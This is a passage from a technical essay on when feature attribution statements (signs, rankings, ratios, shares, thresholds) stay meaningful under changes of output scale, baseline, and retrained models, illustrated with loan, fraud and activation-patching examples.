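Activation patching scores an internal part by experiment. Researchers run a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace one part's activation with the stored one. The part's score is how far this moves the output towards "Paris". The corrupted prompt is the baseline.

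The output can be the probability of "Paris" or the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither of these, though it does change a single logit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that the choice between them can still change the conclusion. They patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, and compared the last token of the subject's name with the middle tokens. When they corrupted the name with random noise, the last token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle tokens on the probability, but 0.77 times their effect on the logit difference.

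Measuring effects by probability can also hide a part that makes the right answer less likely. In a second task, GPT-2 small must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head, numbered 11.10, lowers the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The head's effect was −0.022, and their cut-off for a notable negative effect was about −0.027, so they would have missed it. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

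Accuracy is an even coarser measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same kind of task, and the correct name leads by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. A patch that halves that lead still leaves odds of nearly 6 to 1, so the answer stays the same and accuracy does not change.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it gives a score of zero to a head that raises the logits of all names equally. That score is right for explaining why the model chose "Mary" over "John". But the same head may be the most important part for explaining why the model produced a name at all, and a score of zero would then be misleading.

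## Sign, ranking, ratio and threshold statements about one prediction

Suppose the loan officer has settled what the scores compare: the bank's model, approval as the class, the typical successful applicant as the baseline, the three features and the attribution method. Whether the five sentences about debt are meaningful then depends on what the numbers on the output scale stand for. There are three cases:

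- Only the order of the outputs matters, as for a bank that only ranks applicants. Any increasing change of the output is then admissible.
- Differences between outputs matter too, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. Only linear changes $af + b$ with $a > 0$ are admissible.
- The unit is fixed as well, for example as percentage points. Only adding a constant is admissible, and the constant cancels from every score.

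*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) calls the first kind of scale ordinal and the second interval. If the output has an interval scale, scores from Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value have a ratio scale, because they are built from differences between outputs. Statements about the scores' sign, ranking, ratio and share are then meaningful, but threshold statements are meaningful only if the unit is fixed.

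### Signs and rankings when only the order matters

Marichal reports a theorem that rules out most calculations on ordinal scales. Comparisons between values of a function of several outputs stay the same under every increasing transformation of those outputs only if, for each possible order of the outputs, the function is constant or depends on just one of them. The maximum and the median of five outputs meet this condition, but a weighted sum such as the Shapley value does not. The theorem applies to the function over all possible outputs, so a statement about a single prediction can still hold under every increasing transformation.

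To find out when it does, we can write the difference between two baseline Shapley values as

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} w_S\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr), \qquad w_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}$$

The weights $w_S$ are positive and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Feature $i$ has a higher score than feature $j$ if adding $i$ to a set of other features, drawn with these probabilities, gives a higher output on average than adding $j$ to it.

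Now choose a cut-off $t$, and replace each output with 1 if it is at least $t$ and with 0 otherwise. Any increasing scale is a staircase of such steps, with a positive rise at each successive output. Shapley values add up in the same way, so the difference between two scores is the sum of their differences at all the cut-offs, each multiplied by the height of its step. If $i$ scores at least as high as $j$ at every cut-off, no choice of heights can put $j$ ahead. If $j$ scores higher at even one cut-off, making that step tall enough puts $j$ ahead overall. The ranking $\phi_i \ge \phi_j$ therefore survives every increasing change exactly when, for every $t$,

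$$\sum_{S:\; v(S \cup \{i\}) \,\ge\, t} w_S \;\;\ge \sum_{S:\; v(S \cup \{j\}) \,\ge\, t} w_S$$

Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. Lucchetti, Moretti and Patrone (2013) proved the result for the Shapley value and a family of similar values in *Ranking sets of interacting objects via semivalues*. The argument from cut-offs comes from *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* by Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk. They also show that order-preserving rescaling never changes the ranking if the output has only two values.

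Both papers are about rankings, but the test for signs follows if we add an imaginary feature that the model ignores. Its score is zero on every scale, so $\phi_i$ is positive when $i$ ranks above it. The condition becomes

$$\sum_{S \not\ni i:\; v(S \cup \{i\}) \,\ge\, t} q_S \;\;\ge \sum_{S \not\ni i:\; v(S) \,\ge\, t} q_S, \qquad q_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

where $q_S$ is the usual Shapley weight. In words, the outputs with the feature must dominate the outputs without it.

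### Three warning signs of fraud

Suppose an online shop's model rates orders that an earlier check has flagged, so an order with no further warning signs has even odds of being fraudulent. The model's inputs are whether the card is foreign, whether the delivery address is new and whether the order is large. Its output is the number of times the odds of fraud have doubled from even.

| Signs present | None | Address, order | Card | Address | Order | Card, order | All three | Card, address |
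|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A new address and a large order are each suspicious alone but nearly harmless together, because people who have just moved buy furniture. We can calculate the Shapley values, in sixths, at each cut-off for an order that shows all three signs.

| Output at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
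| Foreign card | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| New address | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Large order | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The foreign card never scores below either of the others, so it has the highest score on every increasing scale. The card and the address never score below zero, so their signs are safe too. The large order fails the sign test at the last cut-off. Its ranking against the new address is also unsafe, because the large order leads at cut-off 4 and the new address leads at 6 and 7. Three familiar scales confirm all of this:

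| Scale | Foreign card | New address | Large order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the odds | 3.17 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Odds | 44.3 | 31.3 | −12.7 |
| Probability, in percentage points | 22.8 | 12.1 | 13.6 |

The foreign card outranks the new address everywhere, even though the address alone gives a higher output than the card alone (3 against 2). When the order is large, the card gives 5 and the address gives 1. The card's higher output therefore exceeds the address's higher output (5 against 3), and its lower output exceeds the address's lower output (2 against 1), which is enough for dominance. With three features and no ties, a ranking is unsafe only if both outputs for one feature lie between the two outputs for the other, as the large order's 4 and 5 lie between the new address's 3 and 7.

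For the bank's applicant, debt lowers the output by more than income does, whether or not her short credit history is present. Income lowers it by more than credit history does, with or without her debt. The ranking of debt, income and credit history therefore stays the same under any increasing transformation of the output, so "debt counted for more than income" requires only that the order of the outputs is meaningful. The same holds for any additive model when all the features change the output in the same direction.

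The number of outputs the full test needs grows quickly with the number of features, and comparing one pair out of 20 features takes about 524,000. An analyst who uses a group of reference cases can still apply the test, but has to pool the outputs from all the comparisons instead of averaging them first.

Integrated Gradients has a similar test. It uses the product of each feature's slope, at each point on the line from baseline to input, and the feature's change from baseline to input. Rescaling the output with a smooth increasing function multiplies all the products at a point by the same positive number, so if $i$ has the larger product at every point, it keeps the larger score on every such scale. If the output rises along the whole line, this condition is also necessary, because a scale can concentrate almost all of its rise near any chosen point. The sign of a score stays the same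 on every such scale if the feature's product never changes sign along the line.

### Ranking by size

"The foreign card had the highest score" ranks features by their signed scores, while "the foreign card had the largest effect" ranks them by the absolute values of those scores. According to *RoSHAP* (2026), analysts who use SHAP to select features typically rank them by mean absolute score, which also ignores sign.

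A ranking by size doesn't depend on which class the analyst explains, whereas explaining refusal instead of approval turns a signed ranking upside down.

But a ranking by size can be less robust when the output scale changes nonlinearly. The foreign card has the highest signed score on every increasing scale, but its score isn't always the largest in size. If we raise 10 to the power of each output, the card scores about 2.0 million and the large order about −3.0 million. To compare the sizes of two scores with opposite signs, we add them at each cut-off instead of subtracting them, because the score that is larger in size determines the sign of the sum. At cut-off 7, the card's 1 and the order's −2 add up to −1, so the order's score is larger in size there.

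### Ratios

A ratio of two scores is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero and nothing but its unit is arbitrary. Attribution scores have a true zero once the baseline is fixed, because under the Dummy axiom in Sundararajan and Najmi, any feature the model ignores scores zero. "Debt counted one and a half times as much as income" is therefore meaningful if differences between the model's outputs are meaningful.

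The ratio can still depend on the method. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, it is 5 to 1 under Integrated Gradients and 3.7 to 1 under the baseline Shapley value. Both ratios stay the same under linear changes of the output, so each supports a meaningful statement, but "the first feature counted five times as much" is neither true nor false until we name the method.

The two ratios also respond differently to a nonlinear change of output scale. Taking the cube root raises the Shapley ratio to 5, while the Integrated Gradients ratio is 5 on every smooth increasing scale because the two slopes are equal at every point of the line. Integrated Gradients ratios are also unaffected by the choice of scale in any other model that applies an increasing function to a weighted sum of its features. Logistic regression is one such model, so an analyst who explains it with Integrated Gradients can report ratios without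 choosing between log-odds and probabilities.

Sometimes we can put limits on a Shapley ratio even if only the order of the outputs matters. For the bank's applicant, debt scores between one and four times as much as income, depending on the cut-off. The scores on any increasing scale are sums of the scores at these cut-offs with positive weights, so the ratio lies between 1 and 4. The ratios for log-odds and probabilities, 1.5 and 1.56, fall in this range. (Conjoint measurement gave exactly 1.5, but it relied on the order of many more applicants and on the scale that makes the model additive.) The officer could therefore say that debt counted for more than income, but less than four times as much, without committing the bank to a scale. The large order in the fraud example has no such range, because the sign of its score can change.

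### Shares

Dividing a score by the gap cancels the unit, so shares are meaningful whenever ratios are. Shares can still badly mislead if scores of opposite sign offset each other.

Suppose one feature scores +5 and another −4.9. The total is 0.1, so the first feature's share is 5,000% and the second's is −4,900%. Both percentages are correct whatever unit the scores are in, but neither describes a part of a whole. They are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the second score were −4.8, the first feature's share would drop to 2,500% although its own score hadn't changed. If the scores cancelled exactly, the shares would be undefined.

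Some analysts avoid this by dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, as researchers do with the edges of an attribution graph. The first feature then has a share of 5/9.9, or about 51%, but it would be false to say that it accounts for 51% of the gap. When all scores have the same sign, as in the loan report, the two definitions give the same shares.

Shares also require completeness, which gradient times input and LIME don't guarantee.

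### Thresholds

A threshold of −1 has no fixed meaning until the officer says it is in log-odds. Even then, a reader may reasonably ask why −1 matters.

A threshold is easier to justify if its unit means something to the person who has to act. With Integrated Gradients, debt lowered the applicant's predicted probability of approval by 26.3 percentage points. A bank can explain why it lists every feature that lowered an applicant's probability by more than 20 points, and the applicant can judge whether 20 is reasonable. Log-odds can also be interpreted in this additive model, where a score of −1.2 divides the odds of approval by 3.3.

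A threshold also needs no unit if it is defined by another difference in the output. Suppose the bank approves everyone with log-odds of at least 0. The applicant's output of −1.0 falls short by 1.0, and her debt's score of −1.2 is larger in size than that shortfall. This remains true in credit-score points, where the debt's score has a size of 34.6 and the shortfall is 28.9. The comparison is useful to her because, in an additive model, it means she would have been approved with the typical successful applicant's debt.

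Whether a feature passes a threshold depends on how the analyst divides up the features. If the bank listed mortgage debt and other debt separately, they might score −0.7 and −0.5, so no feature would be below −1. Income, at −0.8, would also move to the top of the ranking. A lender who wants a fixed number of reasons can take the top three or four features instead. This requires only a ranking, but the lender still has to settle on the list of features.

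### The verdicts in one table

The table assumes a fixed model, class, list of features and coding, and a single baseline for the last two methods. For gradient times input, it also assumes a fixed zero point for each feature. In the rows for gradients and Integrated Gradients, "any increasing" means any smooth increasing change.

| Admissible output changes | Method | Sign | Ranking | Ratio | Share | Threshold |
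|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing | Gradient | Yes | If features share a unit | If features share a unit | No | No |
| Any increasing | Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Any increasing | Integrated Gradients | If it holds all along the line | If it holds all along the line | If constant along the line | If constant along the line | No |
| Any increasing | Baseline Shapley value | If it holds at every cut-off | If it holds at every cut-off | If equal at every cut-off | If equal at every cut-off | No |
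| Linear | Gradient | Yes | If features share a unit | If features share a unit | No | No |
| Linear | Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear | Integrated Gradients, baseline Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| None except adding a constant | Gradient | Yes | If features share a unit | If features share a unit | No | If it names the feature's unit |
| None except adding a constant | Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
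| None except adding a constant | Integrated Gradients, baseline Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rankings in the table are by signed score. Rankings by absolute value have the same verdicts except in the two rows with conditions, where scores of opposite sign need the additional test on their sum.

The gradient methods do well in the upper rows because they use the slopes at a single point. Doing well there doesn't make them better explanations, since those slopes can be zero where the output has flattened out.

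### When the scores are estimates

The verdicts concern exact scores. With three features, a baseline Shapley value needs eight model outputs, but with 20 it needs more than a million, so software usually estimates the scores from a random sample of feature sets. Two runs can give different top features. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists other reasons scores vary, such as the choice of background data and the fitted model.

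*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests for whether a ranking could be an accident of sampling. The first test compares the top feature with every other feature and accounts for the analyst choosing it because its estimate was highest. If its lead over all of them is statistically significant, the test moves on to second place, and so on until a comparison fails. A separate test checks whether the top five features, for example, are the right ones, regardless of their order.

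The experiments used neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The rate of wrongly verified results never exceeded the chosen error level. But on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications with 20 features, using the SHAP software's default sample size of about 2,100 feature sets, the tests could not verify the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs. Even at the 20% level, the median number of verified places in the ranking was only two. A lender who took the top feature from such a report as the main reason for a refusal would often have no statistical basis for choosing it over the second feature.

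More samples help, but the number required grows quickly as the scores get closer. Goldwasser and Hooker estimate it as

$$n' = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the estimated scores, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the individual samples, and $z$ is 1.96 at the 5% level. If both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 0.1 takes about 770 samples per feature and a gap of 0.05 takes about 3,070. If the two true scores are equal, no sample is large enough, and the analyst should report a tie.

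A weaker claim can also be much easier to verify. One of their methods keeps sampling until it can verify the result or reaches 50,000 samples. At the 10% level, it established which features were in the top five on all five datasets, but couldn't reliably establish their order on any dataset. A lender who lists four reasons in no particular order needs only the set. For tree models whose leaf values are uncertain, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) similarly recommends grouping features into tiers when the data can't support a complete ranking.

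These experiments ranked scores by absolute size. Goldwasser and Hooker reversed the sign of each negative estimate and then treated it like any other, which assumes the estimated signs are correct. They expect this assumption to matter little in practice for the top features, whose estimates are usually far from zero.

Sampling more feature sets can't correct errors in the value function itself. Some systems save time by training a second model to approximate $v(S)$. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) shows that if this approximation is never off by more than $\epsilon$, each Shapley value is off by at most $2\epsilon$. The difference between two Shapley values is also off by at most $2\epsilon$, because the weights in its formula add up to 1. This error therefore can't reverse the ranking of two features whose scores differ by more than $2\epsilon$.

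Ratios are more sensitive to error than rankings. Suppose the bank's scores were estimates with a margin of error of 0.3, so that debt is between −1.5 and −0.9 and income is between −1.1 and −0.5. The ratio could then be from about 0.8 to 3, so "one and a half times as much" would be far too precise.

Statistical verification of a ranking applies only to the output scale used. For the fraud detector, a larger sample would make us more certain that the new address ranks above the large order in doublings of the odds, and equally certain that it ranks below it in percentage points.

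## Comparisons across inputs, models and training runs

A bank customer who owes $30,000 asks why her debt scored −1.2 when her neighbour's debt of $20,000 scored −0.6. With the typical successful applicant, who owes $10,000, as the baseline, debt counted twice as much for her as for him. If the baseline is instead the average applicant, who owes $25,000, her debt scores −0.3 and his scores +0.3. The ratio of the scores depends on the baseline, but the difference is −0.6 in both cases, because in an additive model the baseline cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

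If features interact, the difference between two inputs' scores also depends on the baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ and a baseline $(r_1, r_2)$, the baseline Shapley value of the first feature is $(x_1 - r_1)(x_2 + r_2)/2$. The scores for the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 1) then differ by 0.5 with a baseline of (0, 0), and by 1.5 with a baseline of (0, 2). Comparing two people's scores therefore requires the same baseline for both. If a bank compares each declined applicant with similar approved applicants, the baseline changes from one applicant to the next, so the scores in two applicants' decline letters are not comparable.

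### Heat maps and averages

Comparisons between images often fail because the software rescales the scores before drawing them. Suppose a network detects tumours, and its scores for three regions of two scans are as follows.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Scan B | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Either scan, divided by its own maximum | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

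The two rescaled heat maps look the same to a doctor, although the strongest region of scan B contributed no more than the weakest region of scan A. Dividing by the maximum gives each map its own unit. This preserves rankings and ratios within a map, but "region 1 mattered as much in scan B as in scan A" describes only the colours. Some software also subtracts the lowest score first, which shifts the zero point. Scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.6 then become 0, 0.25 and 1, so a region with no effect looks mildly important and a region that counted against a tumour looks irrelevant. With one colour scale for both scans, scan B would correctly appear almost blank.

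To find which features matter in general, analysts usually average the absolute scores over a dataset. This assumes that a one-point change in output matters equally for every input, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose a model is additive and the baseline has log-odds of 0. One applicant differs from the baseline only in feature A, which scores 6. Two others differ only in feature B, which scores 3 for one and 2 for the other.

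| Average absolute score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Percentage points | 16.6 | 27.8 |

The ranking reverses even though no features interact and each applicant has only one nonzero score. In log-odds, the single score of 6 is larger than the other two combined, but in probability it can't add more than 50 percentage points. The average also doesn't show whether scores were positive or negative, and it depends on who is in the dataset and whom they are compared with. When Chen and colleagues explained mortality predictions for older men, sex mattered when the men were compared with the general population but not when they were compared with other older men, and the order of the remaining features changed.

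### Two models with different units

Attribution scores can differ between two models that make the same decisions. If an engineer divides all of a classifier's logits by 2, every attribution score halves, but the same class still has the highest logit, so every decision stays the same. Engineers do make such changes, for example to correct a model whose probabilities are too extreme. The bank's risk department may therefore be wrong to report that its retrained model relies on debt a quarter less because the same applicant's score for debt has gone from −1.2 to −0.9.

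Halving the logits doesn't change any decisions, so for someone who uses only the decisions, it just describes the same model differently, and "the new model relies on debt half as much" is meaningless. But the model has changed for someone who uses the probabilities, because the applicant's predicted probability of approval has risen from 27% to 38%, though the bank still refuses her.

Statisticians have a closely related problem with logistic regression. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, fitted separate regressions to 301 male and 177 female biochemists to predict promotion to associate professor. Each additional article went with a rise of about 8% in the odds of promotion for men and about 4% for women, as if men got twice the reward for the same work. But suppose a person is promoted when an unobserved propensity $y$ passes a threshold:

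$$y = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_J x_J + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random variation of a fixed size, and $\sigma$ is how much the unmeasured influences matter. The regression can estimate only the ratio $\beta_j = \alpha_j/\sigma$, not $\alpha_j$ and $\sigma$ separately. If women's careers vary more for unmeasured reasons, all their coefficients shrink, even if an article helps them just as much. All five of the women's slopes were smaller than the men's. A model with the same $\alpha$'s for both sexes but a different $\sigma$ for each did not fit significantly worse than one with separate coefficients (p = 0.13).

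To compare the groups, Allison must also assume that at least one variable has the same underlying effect on men and women. The ratio of that variable's two coefficients then gives the ratio of the two $\sigma$'s. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warns that the method can have serious problems and should not become routine.

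The same thing happens when two models of one group contain different variables. In artificial data from *Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2010), the coefficient of IQ for going to university rises from 0.80 to 0.99 when the model also includes sex, although sex and IQ are uncorrelated. Girls are more likely to go at every level of IQ, so the curve for everyone together is an average of two steep curves in different places, and this average is flatter than either. Debt's scores may likewise grow when a bank adds a useful feature to its model, even if the new feature is unrelated to debt. Mood notes that omitting such an unrelated variable doesn't affect the direction of an effect or the relative sizes of effects within one model. Statements about these therefore remain valid when each model has its own unknown unit.

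The parallel is limited because nobody can observe a propensity for promotion, whereas anyone who can run the bank's two models can observe their log-odds. "Debt lowered the log-odds by 1.2 in the old model and by 0.9 in the new one" is therefore a valid comparison of two outputs. Allison allows that comparing coefficients may be acceptable for purely descriptive purposes, and Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replies to Mood that researchers often can do what they think they can. The word "relies" causes the problem because it suggests that both models have something behind their outputs that is measured in the same unit.

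Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. This is what each does to the score for debt when the logits are halved:

| How the bank reports debt | Original model | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Percentage points, by Integrated Gradients | −26.3 | −14.5 |
| Share of the gap | 48% | 48% |
| Rank among the three features | First | First |

Probabilities have a unit everyone understands. *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (2009) recommends them for Allison's problem, since a predicted probability doesn't depend on how we divide a coefficient into $\alpha$ and $\sigma$. Probabilities don't cancel the halving, however. They are the right choice when the bank acts on the probabilities, but not when it acts only on decisions.

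Shares cancel a change in scale that is common to all the scores. *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), a study of electric-car drivers in Britain, compares ratios of effects because its two outcomes have different scales. If all three of the applicant's scores fell by a quarter after retraining, debt's share would still be 48%, and the department would have no evidence of a shift from debt to other features. But a share also depends on the other features' scores. If only credit history changed, from −0.5 to −1.0, debt's share would drop to 40% while its own score stayed at −1.2. Ranks would not show that change, since debt would still come first. I would report the raw scores for all features along with the shares, so that readers can see which scores changed.

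### Statements that hold for every equally good model

Retraining can produce many models with nearly the same accuracy but different attribution scores. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) propose keeping only the statements that are true of all of them. They fix a tolerance $\epsilon$ and consider every model of a given kind whose average error on the data is at most $\epsilon$. A feature stays in the explanation if its score has the same sign in all these models, and one feature ranks above another only if its score is larger in absolute value in all of them.

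Laberge and colleagues motivate their approach with five neural networks trained on simulated data in which the first two features play identical roles. Four networks rank the second feature above the first. The fifth reverses that order and has the second-lowest test error of the five. Averaging the scores gives 4.65 for the second feature and 3.90 for the first, though the formula that generated the data treats the two identically. Instead of averaging, they leave the two unordered and report only that both rank above the third. They drop the fourth feature, which has no effect in the formula, because its score is positive in some networks and negative in others.

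The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. Requiring unanimity keeps it consistent, because if A ranks above B and B above C in every model, then A ranks above C in every model. A majority rule doesn't guarantee this. If three models rank the features ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

Laberge and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. The first had 1,446 houses and 15 features, and they accepted every additive model whose error was within 200 dollars of the best model's. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52 thousand dollars, these models predicted prices from 40 to 83 thousand. Its poor quality and small ground floor were the most important features, with neither ranked above the other. The missing garage lowered the predicted price in the best model but not in all the others, so the method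 left it out. For a house that sold for 466 thousand, the quality rating ranked first in every model.

The second dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Laberge and colleagues fitted their own models to its scores and compared two men. One was a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, whom COMPAS had scored 6 out of 10. The other was a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, whom it had scored 3. In the best-fitting model, race explained part of the gap. In other models whose loss was at most 2% higher, race had a negative score. Age raised the younger man's score and was the most important feature in all of the models. Laberge and colleagues caution that this doesn't settle how COMPAS works, since their models used 7 features and COMPAS uses 137.

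The third was census data on 48,842 people, with random forests that predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every forest made of at least 798 of them. About 54% of the possible statements about the signs and order of the scores held in all of these forests. For one woman with a wrongly low prediction, the score for gender was close to zero in every forest, and they suggest that a company could use such a result in court. I would be more careful, because any two of these forests share at least 596 trees and so resemble each other far more than forests trained separately might. Laberge and colleagues also describe them as only part of the full set of equally good forests.

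The method also needs a way to search the whole set of good models. The researchers have one for additive models, one kind of kernel model and random forests, but not for neural networks. They know of no principled way to choose the tolerance, and a larger tolerance always leaves fewer statements on which all the good models agree.

### Correlated features

For linear models, the mathematics shows which statements are likely to survive. Over all models with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$, a score, or a sum or difference of scores, stays within

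$$s \pm \sqrt{\epsilon - \epsilon_{\min}}\;\sqrt{a^{\top}A^{-1}a}$$

where $s$ is its value in the best-fitting model, $\epsilon_{\min}$ is that model's error, $a$ lists how much each weight counts towards the quantity, and $A$ contains the average products of the features. Take an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on two features with a correlation of $\rho$. For the difference between their scores, $a^{\top}A^{-1}a$ is $2/(1-\rho)$, and for the sum it is $2/(1+\rho)$. Compared with uncorrelated features, a correlation of 0.95 makes the range of the difference about 4.5 times as wide and the range of the sum 28% narrower. The data tell us well how much the two features contributed together, but poorly which of them contributed more.

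Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general result about such features. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP score, and define three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher importance in the model. It is stable if it is the same for all the models considered, and complete if it orders every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness of scores.)

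To prove this, suppose two of the models give features $j$ and $k$ opposite orders. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking then puts $j$ above $k$ for both models. But one of the models gives $k$ the higher importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. The same argument applies if $k$ is ranked above $j$.

The argument is valid, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it by computer, but it assumes the opposite orders. According to their subtitle, no such ranking exists "under collinearity", meaning when features are strongly correlated, but correlation alone isn't enough to produce opposite orders. In their data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much, and their order stayed stable. The models also have to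 differ. When the training software used all the rows and columns every time, 50 random seeds produced identical rankings.

To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with random subsets of rows and columns, and looked at all pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if any such pair had its less common order in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 93% of those with at least 20 features and 35% of those with fewer.

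The paper's introduction describes the 68% as datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the survey counted any dataset with at least one unstable pair, even one near the bottom of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues also call the figure a conservative lower bound, since 20 models often miss a pair whose true rate is exactly 10%. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in some places and 60% in others, but their table gives 60% for a true rate of 15%. The survey can also overcount. According to the same table, a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted. With 30 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would be counted in about nine datasets out of ten, which may partly explain why large datasets look so much worse.

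A simulation in the same paper is closer to the bank's situation. It uses 25 models and 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason for denial depended on which model was used.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training 25 models and averaging the importance of each feature. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the rate at which pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. Some pairs need many more models. The number required for an error rate of 5% is about

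$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies between models. For the least stable pair in a breast-cancer dataset, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models. With 25, its order still changed 29.8% of the time. Features that are equally important on average remain tied, however many models the analyst trains.

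Scores averaged across models describe the models as a group and may be false of any one of them. Suppose salary scores −1.0 and bonus −0.2 in the model that refused an applicant, and the scores are reversed in a retrained copy. Each feature then averages −0.6. "Salary and bonus counted equally" is a fair description of the two models together but false of the one that refused her. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns a set of models and that one fixed model has a reproducible ranking, yet they call the averaged ranking a defensible basis for the reasons American lenders must give. That is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's requirement that the reasons describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. A lender could more safely group the five kinds of income and give "income" as the reason, provided that the group also ranks first in the model that made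 the decision.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* describes a check that takes less computation than retraining many models. It keeps the structure of the trees and calculates how far the scores could move if the training data had contained a few more cases with unknown outcomes. For example, a leaf in which 20 of 60 people have diabetes predicts 20/60, but with one more person it would predict either 20/61 or 21/61. The method adds a small number of such cases wherever they would move a score the most, and reports the lowest and highest scores that result.

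With two added cases, one patient's low glucose scored between 0.133 and 0.141 in absolute value, and her low body mass index between 0.122 and 0.135. These ranges overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly above age, at 0.053 to 0.073. A second patient's glucose clearly ranked first, at 0.334 to 0.365, with no other feature above 0.114. Checking whether ranges overlap is a cautious test, because the extremes of the two ranges may require different added cases. Calculating the range of the difference between two scores would settle the order of more pairs.

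The paper also compared the widths of these ranges with how much the scores varied across 100 retrained models. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests, but only between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees, whose structure can change completely with new data. A high correlation shows that the method identifies which scores are likely to move most, but it doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough to cover the changes retraining would cause.

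### Agreement and meaningfulness

We can test whether a statement is invariant by checking that it is true in all units, or that it is true of all good models. These tests differ because a change of units only gives another description of the same model, while replacing one good model with another changes the model's behaviour. The models that priced the same house at $40,000 and $83,000 behave differently, even if their average errors are similar.

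A statement can be meaningful without holding across models. "Debt lowered this applicant's log-odds by 1.2 compared with the typical successful applicant" is true of the bank's model in any currency, even if it would be false of a retrained copy. Agreement across models also doesn't make a statement meaningful. Every copy of the bank's model might have a steeper slope for credit history than for debt, but that ranking would still reverse if the bank measured credit history in months.

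Agreement among all the models in a set is better understood as part of the statement itself. "In every additive model within 200 dollars of the lowest error on these 1,446 houses, quality contributed most to this prediction" is a statement about a set of models. It has to specify the kind of model, the data and the tolerance, as well as a baseline and an output scale, because the first three are choices that determine which models are in the set.

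## What a meaningful attribution statement does not show about the model's behaviour

People can draw a false conclusion from a statement about a score even when the statement is true in every unit and in every equally good model. The following example uses three models that each have a single feature.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score at 3, baseline 0 | Output at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
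| $\min(2x,\ 5-x)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $\min(x,\ 2)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\max(0,\ x-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

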